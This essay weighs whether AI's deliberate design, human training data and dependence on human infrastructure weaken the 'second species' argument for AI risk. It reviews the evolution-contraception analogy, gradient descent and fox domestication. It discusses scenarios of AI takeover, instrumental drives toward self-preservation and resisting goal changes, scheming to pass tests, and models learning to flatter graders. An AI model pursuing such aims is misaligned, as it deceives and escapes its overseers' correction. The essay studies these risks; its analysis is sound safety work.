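# Does it matter that AI, unlike early humans, is built on purpose, trained on human data and dependent on human infrastructure?

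## The comparison with human origins and the three differences

The second species argument for fearing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a comparison with human origins. Humans control most of what happens to other large animals, seemingly because of their minds rather than their strength. If people build machines with better minds than their own, control could pass to the machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide.

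Critics reply that AI differs from early humans in three ways: companies build it on purpose, train it largely on what people have written, and run it on machines that people make, power and repair. No ape designed humans, taught them its language or supplied what they needed to live. Whether these differences matter is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. *Incumbents* are those who hold the dominant position before a newcomer arrives, here meaning other apes and early human relatives in the case of human origins, and present-day humans in the case of AI. *Displacement* is the incumbents' loss of control over their own future, whether or not they die out.

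### The argument and its versions

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning in steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The first premise is that humans dominate other animals because humans are more cognitively capable. For example, where people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it. The argument then infers that if another "species" with superior abilities appears, it will take control from humans, and most of the future's value will be lost. The last premise is that AI will be that species. The argument depends most on the middle step, which generalizes from the only case anyone has observed.

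Russell's version of the comparison, from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is about autonomy as much as extinction. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a passage in which he writes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally created the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2015. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

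Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. In its short version, the argument is that AIs will become better than people at the tasks that keep people in control of the world, and if their goals do not include obeying people, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo admits that this relies on vague concepts, and he replaces it with four claims. The first is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and the second is that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. The third is that the goals will be misaligned, meaning that the AIs will pursue aims their makers did not intend and people would not want. The fourth is that the AIs will gain control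 of humanity's future. He thinks there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build superhuman intelligence, and next most confident that misaligned superhuman agents would take control. His doubts are mainly about the agents' goals. He is less sure that these would be misaligned, and least sure that the agents would pursue large goals of their own at all.

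The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them, and that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. More important to him, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI. He bases his own case for concern instead on six premises about incentives, goals and power. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it at more than 10%.

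In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced the species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second, more powerful advanced species, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, and he repeats that the logic is very far from airtight.

People who argue that a gap in intelligence leads to a loss of control usually include other steps in between. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, breaks speakers' reasoning into chains of steps. Twelve speakers gave 14 chains in which an AI with aims contrary to human welfare starts to seek self-preservation and resources, and pushes humanity aside. Only four speakers, in six chains, went directly from an intelligence gap to an AI that nobody can control.

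### Apes and humans since the split

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the gorilla lineage and the one that led to humans and chimpanzees to 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago. The human and chimpanzee lines split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The population from which the gorilla lineage split was no more gorilla than human, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that gorillas made humans. Nobody planned the emergence of humans, which a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) attributes to pure chance.

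Human control over the other apes is easy to see today. Mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s, and conservation work has brought them back to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. The decline and the recovery illustrate displacement equally well, because both depended on what people did. Some gorillas are now well looked after, but they have no say in how people treat them.

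### The three differences at their strongest

People often first respond to the comparison by pointing out that orangutans did not invent humans. This objection is stronger than it sounds. Evolution had no purpose and nobody checked early humans for signs of ambition, whereas AI companies choose what a system learns from, test it before release, and can retrain or withdraw it when it behaves badly. Some critics conclude that ape history offers almost no evidence about AI, and that whatever happens with AI will happen for quite different reasons.

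Training on human data sharpens the contrast. Current AI systems take their language and most of their concepts from human writing, including a great deal about how people ought to treat each other, whereas early humans did not get their ideas from gorillas. AI systems also need human infrastructure such as electricity to keep running, while a band of early humans could feed itself without help from any other ape.

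In 2024, the researcher Matthew Barnett described a future for AI shaped by both design and data. He expected AIs to emerge within human society, where people would deliberately shape them for largely human roles. They would share most human ideas about the physical and social world because they learned from human data. They would be everywhere, working with people and even keeping hundreds of millions of them company, and people would evaluate, inspect and select them throughout. He expected progress to be incremental and oversight to grow with AI's effects.

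Barnett's wider complaint was that people choose analogies for the mood they create. He observed that someone who compares AI with a chimpanzee raised in a human home could just as well have picked a golden retriever.

One critic replied that Barnett's own picture is an analogy. Describing AIs as entering a society and finding their place in it brings to mind human children, and children who spend a lot of time with their community mostly do grow up attached to it. If we instead imagine an opaque system whose goals somehow come from a snapshot of the internet, the same facts sound alarming: it is everywhere, it talks to everyone, and it offers friendship. Barnett answered that he meant the passage as a picture, not an argument. That seems fair, but it means the picture can't settle anything, and we still need to find out which features of AI matter, and for which conclusion.

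### When a difference counts

A difference between two compared cases, or disanalogy, weakens the comparison only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. The writer Michael Shermer has argued that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature, because humans have emotions and computers do not. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) counters with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which destroys its target without feeling aggression. If harm requires only that a system works out steps towards a goal, the computer's lack of anger does not weaken the analogy.

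Three conditions together allowed humans to displace gorillas. Humans were more capable. Their aims conflicted with the gorillas', since wanting the same land was enough to create a conflict. And they could clear a forest without the gorillas' cooperation. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the gorillas' position would have been different. Humans with no use for the forest might have left it alone, and humans who needed gorilla labour to fell the trees would have had to bargain for it, or at least keep the gorillas alive and working.

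*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* has a similar list for AI: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal at odds with what almost everyone wants, and no way to change the goal or shut the system down. The last item is weaker than the ability to act without cooperation, because a system might defeat every attempt to switch it off this week and still fail next year for lack of spare parts.

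Design and training data bear on whether an AI's aims conflict with ours. If developers can choose what an AI pursues, or if it absorbs human values along with human text, there may be little or no conflict, though an AI that does exactly what a few people want can still be in conflict with everyone else. Dependence on human infrastructure bears on whether AI can act alone. None of the three differences makes AI less capable. Companies design AI to be more capable, and human data, if anything, gives it a head start.

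Some people doubt the argument from capability for other reasons. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean much. Russell replies, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this does them little good.

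In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that humans differ from chimpanzees because they have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Humans were the first to develop these, he argues, and no later species can repeat that step. An AI might do physics better than people do, but it cannot be the first to develop it. Vinding also doubts that the human range of ability is as narrow as people assume. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, a beginner is rated about 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and estimates for a perfect player are around 3600, so most of the range lies between the weakest and strongest human players.

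That is a good reason to doubt that AI will be as baffling to people as science is to chimpanzees, but not a good reason to feel safe. Vinding himself notes that with a gap of 700 points, the weaker player wins about 1.5% of the time. Displacement requires an advantage that affects who wins, and the loser can still understand how the winner did it.

### Would an AI that never evolved seek power?

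In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that a conflict over power has no reason to arise. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, which in their view leads to the impulse to dominate others. AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed that instinct.

The standard answer is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that survival, resources and power help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. In Russell's example, even a coffee-fetching robot has some reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Carlsmith gives a list that goes back to Bostrom and, before him, to Steve Omohundro. An agent with nearly any objective has reason to preserve itself, to stop others from changing its objective, to improve its own thinking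 and its technology, and to acquire resources. The premise is that power is useful, even to things that never evolved, so the argument does not rely on instinct or on the fact that humans seek power.

Carlsmith illustrates the point with an experiment by the AI company OpenAI. Two teams of simple agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to shut the seekers out by locking blocks in place, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. Then the hiders learned to reach the ramp first and lock it in their room. The ramp was of no direct use to the hiders, but taking it kept the seekers from using it. It is unclear how much the agents planned, and the space was tiny, but nobody rewarded them for controlling anything.

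Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false for some kinds of system. It concerns AIs that plan, understand how power would serve them, and pursue some objective their makers did not intend. He also considers the objection that plenty of people show little interest in power. He answers that it makes no sense for most people to spend their lives trying to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so whether agents seek power depends on how easily they can get it. Ngo, however, concludes that humans owe their success not to intelligence alone but also to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". If so, one still has to explain where an AI would get a comparably strong drive.

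Carlsmith draws a stronger objection from Zador and LeCun's, one that does not depend on instinct. AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce systems that don't seek power. Perhaps it is not that hard to train a system not to seek power, over a wide enough range of situations, if developers try. The hide-and-seek result is no evidence against this, since OpenAI was not trying to discourage the agents from grabbing ramps.

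In this form, the objection depends on AI being built on purpose. Carlsmith has a doubt about it. A system with a faulty objective and a good understanding of the world could see that power would serve its objective, yet its planning would have to skip over that fact every time. He allows that training may easily select for such planning, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can observe, but it still feels to him like "a delicate dance".

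### What developers control, and the test for each case

Developers currently try to build the AI they want by training it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a network of billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. In *pretraining*, the first stage, software runs the network over an enormous quantity of text, most of it by people, and adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet much of an assistant. The later stages, called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Developers give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more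 likely.

Human data therefore comes in mainly through pretraining, and the developers' intentions mainly through post-training. No one writes an aim directly into the system at any stage. Carlsmith describes a system that developers train to reach the exit of a maze, where every exit in training happens to have a green arrow. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. If it does, it will still score perfectly in training, and nobody will notice until it meets a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. He adds that some researchers think natural selection shaped human motives in a similar way.

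A good grasp of human concepts doesn't guarantee the right aim either. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers train agents to collect bananas in a world where success requires understanding people. The agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and might behave well as long as people give them bananas for it, while still wanting only bananas. The main difficulty with taking comfort from the human data is that a system can learn what people value, as part of becoming capable, without coming to value the same things.

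Each difference, however large, counts against the comparison only if it removes one of the conditions for displacement rather than changing how the newcomer meets it. If developers who want a harmless system can reliably get one, the conflict of aims disappears, and the comparison with the gorillas fails on that condition. If training leaves the system with aims that nobody chose, the conflict remains and only its origin is new. The same test applies to dependence. A newcomer that can never do without the incumbents' willing help is in a different position from early humans. One that needs the help only until machines can do the work, or that can simply pay for it, may still reach the position humans reached, but in a different way.

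## Contraception and the aims of natural selection

The best-known reason to doubt that developers will get the aims they train for comes from human evolution. Natural selection has favored genes that spread for as long as there has been life. Yet most people do not care about spreading their genes. They want sex, sweet food and friendship, and many use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They argue that if such a strict process produced minds that want something else, training an AI hard for one thing will not make it want that thing.

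Natural selection had no purpose, however, and developers do. How much of the argument survives depends on what a purpose lets a trainer do.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Biologists measure the success of a gene variant by its *fitness*. Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023). If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. A gene variant that raises the survival rate to 1.33% has a fitness of about 4. If both kinds start in equal numbers, the fitter kind makes up almost 90% of the moths after seven generations. *Inclusive* genetic fitness also counts the copies a gene gains when its carriers help others who carry it, for example by feeding a sister's children.

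In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why people don't care only about inclusive genetic fitness, even though the number of copies alone decided which genes became common. Creatures that cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce, and so wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people want proxies, things that used to go along with reproduction. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's supplement, they point out that people compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Many people do want a family, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is a wish to spread genes. They imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other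 molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, although their children would then carry none of their genes.

People care about things that went along with genetic fitness rather than fitness itself, and the worry is that an AI might similarly end up caring about things that went along with kindness in training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, given enough technology, such an AI would invent the equivalent of birth control and pursue something that no person would recognise as kindness.

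### Whether people stopped doing what selection favoured

Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example. People limited the size of their families long before the pill, at least by infanticide and neglect. Farmers, for whom children are an asset, have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. In Sotala's view, selection gave people desires for sex, for children and for looking after children, along with a tendency to weigh those desires against their circumstances, as a couple who stop at one child today still do.

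Sotala also denies that fitness was ever the target of natural selection. In England, selection favoured pale moths until factory soot blackened the cities, then dark moths, and then pale ones again when the air cleared. Fitness is a measure that biologists calculate for whichever trait selection favours at the time. Developers who train a network to classify pictures keep the same target throughout, so Sotala expects AIs to stick more closely to what they were trained for than people did to what evolution selected for.

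The point about a constant target is good, but his hopeful conclusion is about an AI trained only for something like human values. Developers train current language models to predict text, to please the people who rate their answers, and to pass tests of coding and mathematics, then sell the result as one assistant. This training is closer to the mixture of pressures that Sotala describes in moths and people. The example of the DNA-free child also doesn't depend on when people began to limit their families.

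Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He argues that if intelligence commonly turned animals away from reproducing, we should see traces, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. There are none, and measured by reproduction, human intelligence was an enormous success.

He is right about the past, but that is only limited reassurance. Human genes spread as a by-product of people pursuing other things, and they will keep spreading only as long as those things require genes. If an AI treated people as people treat their genes, people would do well only while their welfare happened to serve the AI's goals.

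### What changes when the trainer has a purpose

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, described two advantages that developers have over natural selection. One is that they can train for a concept the system already has. Early humans had no idea of inclusive genetic fitness, so they could not want it. Selection could only shape their responses to things their brains could detect, such as a sweet taste or a crying baby. A language model picks up some idea of honesty and harm from human text before its developers start turning it into an assistant. When they then reward honest behaviour, the reward can strengthen a concept the model already has.

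The reward does not necessarily strengthen that concept. Carlsmith claims only that human concepts are available to shape an AI's motives, which they were not in evolution. His example of agents that understand good behaviour perfectly and still want only bananas applies here too. Still, a target is easier to hit if the system can represent it, and this part of the evolution argument does not carry over to AI.

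The other advantage is testing. AI companies do red teaming, which means searching for situations in which a system behaves badly. Nobody tested early humans in a simulated modern environment where contraception was available. Carlsmith remarks that such a test would have worked. People would not have hidden their use of condoms from a tester, who would have found the problem at once and could then have changed the training.

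Yudkowsky and Soares expect some bad behaviour to slip through such tests, and each round of retraining could create new problems. Carlsmith thinks developers can make a great deal of progress by training a system one way, trying it in new situations and seeing what happens. But he makes an exception for *scheming*, where a system behaves well under test in order to get past the testers. The results then don't show how it will behave later, so developers have to rule out scheming by some other method before they can trust the tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has the same doubt in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he compares testing an AI for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from how they answer, but you shouldn't rely on it.

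So testing is most useful against the kind of failure that contraception illustrates, which involves no concealment, and least useful against a system that knows it is being tested and has a reason to pass. Carlsmith said in that talk that nobody had yet seen an AI reason that it should scheme to take over because its values were alien to humans. He counted this as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares because he thought AIs were already nearly capable of such reasoning, and he said he would change his mind if it appeared.

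Developers can also choose an easier target. Carlsmith thinks the evolution argument gets much of its force from an older argument, in which an AI becomes an all-powerful ruler and any flaw in its values ruins the future. He would not trust a human in that role either. Companies are mostly trying to build an assistant that follows instructions safely. It might refuse an order it finds abhorrent, but it would not resist being retrained or shut down. He knows of no argument that small errors in training would defeat that aim.

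Carlsmith compares such errors to those of programs that classify images. Someone can add a faint pattern to a photograph of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The same program can still do decently on ordinary new photographs. To argue that an AI's strangeness will lead to catastrophe, one has to show that the AI is strange in the situations that matter and that its strange behavior there would be to grab power. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares have shown either.

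Carlsmith still worries about this, because his hope depends on companies testing a system at the same level of ability it will have when they release it. He imagines getting to know a simulated human brain very well, then giving it an intelligence drug that alters its psychology and immediately sending it into a dangerous situation. What you had learned about it before the drug would be much less useful. Someone in the audience described a company hurrying to put a million copies of a week-old type of AI in charge of its research because a rival had stolen the previous version. Carlsmith agreed that methods that worked on the old type might fail on the new one.

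### One training run or many

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is the most direct attack on the contraception argument. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept earlier systems well behaved stop working. People who predict it often cite human history as a precedent for both the sudden increase in ability and the loss of the original aim.

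Pope argues that early and modern humans are separate training runs of much the same learning system on different data. A person's brain learns throughout life from pleasure, pain and surprise, so someone who grows up today learns from today's world. The usual account, which Pope rejects, is that selection trained humans in one environment and their behaviour stopped matching what selection had favoured once they were in another. The AI equivalent of Pope's account would be to train a model on one set of data, train a fresh copy on another, and observe that the two behave differently. That result would be unsurprising, and it would reveal little about whether a single model keeps its aims when people start to use it.

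Pope explains the leap in human ability in a similar way. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, in his account, nearly all of this learning was lost when the learner died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, by teaching and imitation, so the contrast is probably less stark than he describes. AI companies do not discard billions of steps of learning for each one they keep, so Pope concludes that they cannot produce a similar leap by preserving lost learning.

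To repeat evolution's failure, he argues, a developer would have to deliberately create a learner inside the training process, leave human values out of what it learns from, give it billions of times more computing effort than the process supervising it, and let it run unmonitored. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers would have nothing to learn from the explosions.

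Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He questions why it should matter whether anyone creates such a learner deliberately, since it either comes into existence or it doesn't. He adds that if a car company really had fitted landmines as hubcaps and gone on to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing about car companies.

Mowshowitz's better reply is that if people's aims depend so heavily on what each brain learns from, an AI's aims will depend on the details of its training too. Companies keep training new and more capable systems, on new data and with new techniques, and he doesn't see why that should reassure anyone. He also objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that if people had turned out to be devoted to spreading their genes, everyone would count it as a reason to expect AIs to adopt their training targets,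 so the opposite finding must be some evidence that they won't.

Contraception also fits Pope's picture less well than he suggests. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, so the first women to take it had done most of their learning before it was available, and they used it to get what they already wanted. Pope could answer that a lifetime of rewards had shaped what they wanted, and that fitness was never one of those rewards. I think this is correct, but the question then becomes whether the rewards developers give AI are any closer to what the developers intend.

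Pope's objection defeats the strong version of the argument, in which human history predicts that a trained AI will abandon its aims on release. A weaker claim still holds. A process can select for one result over an immense period, with no exceptions, and still produce minds that want something else, so intense training does not guarantee that an AI will have the intended aim. We cannot learn from evolution how often such a mismatch occurs when the trainer can name the target and check the result.

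### Selection on genes and gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's numbers through a procedure called *gradient descent*. For each batch of text, software calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the billions of numbers would have improved the network's predictions, then shifts them all a little in the better direction. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Mutations arise by chance and become more common if their carriers leave more descendants. Selection also acts on the brain only indirectly, through genes that influence how it grows and what it finds rewarding, and the brain's development also depends on experience.

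Natural selection stores its results in far less space than AI training does. The human genome contains about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemical letters. Recording a letter takes two bits, so the genome amounts to 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give this figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, and note that a lot of the genome is repetitive. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, 1,080 times as much as the genome. The comparison is rough, since the genome also has to specify the body, and nobody knows how much of the genome or the network relates to aims. But the genome clearly can't list a person's opinions one by one, while a network has space for a huge number of separate habits.

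Optimists and pessimists both cite this difference in support of their views. *AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Pope, makes the optimistic case. It argues that developers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. The brain's built-in reward circuits use much cruder methods, but they still give most people fairly predictable drives, such as affection for their own children. Developers play the same role for a network as those circuits do for the brain, with better tools. The essay was written when reinforcement learning was a fairly small last step in making a chatbot. Its central claim is that feedback can precisely target the part of the network that produced the behaviour.

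Yudkowsky and Soares think people are honest, to the extent that they are, because genes could carry so little information. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends. A few genes could not encode a complete guide to when a lie is safe, and people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge that. Genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like friends. Gradient descent has room for the complete guide, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it is under much less pressure to produce real honesty. They accept that it somewhat favors simple solutions, and other researchers think it strongly favors them, so it is unclear how much the extra room matters.

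A made-up example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a person grades a model's answers to 1,000 questions and is mistaken about 20 of them. A model that always tells the truth scores 980, while one that always says what the grader believes scores 1,000. With a very narrow channel, there might not be room for the grader's 20 mistakes, and "tell the truth" would be the best rule that fits. A wide channel has room for all of them, so training favours the model that says what the grader believes. If the grader made no mistakes, the two models would earn the same score and training would favour neither.

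Belrose and Pope are right that gradient descent shapes a network far more finely than natural selection shaped the brain, but it shapes the network to fit the feedback. This finer control helps developers if their feedback distinguishes honesty from its appearance, and hurts them otherwise. Fitting the feedback is also how systems come to pass tests in ways nobody intended. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one character objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. That training works, but the evidence of success is nearly always the system's behaviour, and the behaviour of a system that had learned to flatter would look excellent too.

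### Grown, not crafted

Developers mostly can't look inside a network to see which of the two models they have. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that AI engineers write ordinary, readable code that adjusts the network's numbers. An expert can understand this code well and still know very little about what the numbers do. When people ask for a new ability, they get a mostly working answer that the procedure stumbled on, rather than one an engineer chose.

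Amodei, who heads an AI company, agrees. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody knows in detail why a language model summarising a financial document picks one word over another. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah, who says that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the developer to a gardener, who picks the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis. Developers likewise choose the general design of the network, the kind of data and the training procedure, but nobody designs the mechanism that does the thinking, which emerges from these choices.

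Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside these networks, are trying to change that. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million identifiable concepts inside one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so this was perhaps 3% of the total. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Amodei expected a reliable "brain scan" for AI within five to ten years, and worried that very powerful systems would arrive first.

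Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to go further and control what a model learns from each piece of training data. It calls this "intentional design", which suggests that developers don't yet design their models in that sense. The company has a stake in the idea, and its essay presents a plan more than a result.

AI is built on purpose, but it may not have the aims its developers intended. Because AI companies have a purpose, they can notice that a system is not what they wanted and retrain it, and they can settle for a modest aim such as following instructions safely. Gorillas' ancestors could do none of this, so a conflict of aims between AI and people is less likely than the contraception story suggests, and easier to correct while it is small. But the network receives only examples and scores, not the purpose itself. Developers who care about the difference between the aims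 they intended and those the system learned have to find it by testing, before the system is in a position where their approval no longer matters.

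## Dogs and tame foxes: animals shaped by human selection

People bred animals for the behaviour they wanted long before anyone understood heredity. Dogs that attack people, for example, are seldom allowed to breed. Domestication is a closer parallel to AI development than human origins are, because in both cases people do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population *domesticated* if people control which of its members reproduce, and *feral* if it has escaped that control.

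If developers can shape AI as breeders shaped wolves into dogs, they might remove the conflict of aims between AI and people without understanding how the systems work inside. The opposing view is that competition will mostly determine which AIs are selected, and will favour those that look after themselves. The best-documented case of breeding for friendliness is an experiment with foxes in Siberia.

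### The Novosibirsk foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and ran the experiment in Novosibirsk until he died in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, describes how the team chose which animals to breed.

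When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. This was done once in a cage and once in an enclosure with other pups, where the pup could approach the person or ignore them. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then assigned it to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added a higher class called the "domesticated elite".

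By the 1990s the team typically let no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed, choosing them only for tameness. Nobody trained the foxes, which spent most of their lives in cages and met people only briefly, so the team could attribute changes in their behaviour to breeding.

Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, their share was 70 to 80%.

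The foxes' bodies had changed as well. After 12 generations, the resting level of stress hormones in their blood was slightly more than half that of a comparison group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Their pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, instead of six, which gave them longer to get used to people. The team had never selected for hormone levels, so the drop is separate evidence that the foxes were calmer and had not just become good at one test.

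### One generation in numbers

Breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of all the animals. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic effects that parents reliably pass on.

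To estimate the genetic share, Trut's team crossed foxes of different temperaments, swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. Trut does not give a selection differential (S), but the breeding shares imply one if tameness follows a bell curve. The top 5% of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% averages 1.40. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a population lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) Fathers and mothers contribute equally, so S is the average of the two figures, 1.73.

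R = 0.35 × 1.73 ≈ 0.61 standard deviations

At that rate, an average pup would be tamer than about 73% of its parents' generation. This figure doesn't depend much on the exact shares of foxes allowed to breed. *Human Social Evolution*, a paper on whether humans domesticated themselves, reports that the breeders selected about the tamest 10% in each generation, which gives almost the same result.

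The foxes changed more slowly than that. On the same bell-curve assumption, the elite's share rose from 2% to 18% in four generations, a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, and then to 35% over the next ten, a shift of only about 0.05 per generation. Several things could explain this. Some of the genetic 35% may depend on combinations of genes that parents do not reliably pass on. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have pulled the average back. And selection gradually reduces the variation it acts on.

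### Where the founders came from

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the ancestry of Belyaev's founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. The popular version of the story, in which he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations, leaves out this history. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and mothers often ate their young, but two farmers on the island had their first breeding pair by 1883. Experts of the time linked docility to having more offspring, and the island's foxes became unusually friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, holding one. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur-farm industry.

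Genetic tests support this history. Researchers examined mitochondrial DNA, which foxes inherit from their mothers, in 24 animals from the experiment, and all of it matched that of Canadian foxes. Belyaev had also favoured exceptionally calm animals as founders.

Trut had already written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, so the critique undermines the popular story more than the breeding result. It does limit what we can infer from the result about a population with no friendly members, because Belyaev concentrated a friendliness that some farm foxes already had. When he tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity, and the experiment ended.

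Lord and colleagues are more sceptical about Belyaev's larger theory, that selection for tameness alone also produces floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Some foxes on Prince Edward Island already had white patches and, occasionally, floppy ears. A trait can also become common by chance in a population descended from so few animals. Few people doubt that selection for tameness made the foxes tamer, but it is therefore unclear how many side effects it has.

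AI developers can create new variation by changing the training, so they depend less on their starting stock than Belyaev did. But methods that work on systems that are already fairly cooperative may not work on one that isn't.

### Does natural selection apply to AI?

The breeder's equation is the same whether a scientist picks the calm foxes or a hard winter kills the nervous ones. The theory of natural selection is just as general, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses that generality to argue that AI development will tend to produce selfish systems.

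*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ from one another, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI seems to meet all three. Companies make many different systems. They build each new one from the data, designs and code of earlier ones, or imitate a rival's. Accurate, cheap and convenient systems then get more users and imitators. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will certainly act on AI, and that the open question is how strongly. He expects it to be strong if there are many varied systems, they change quickly, and companies or countries compete hard.

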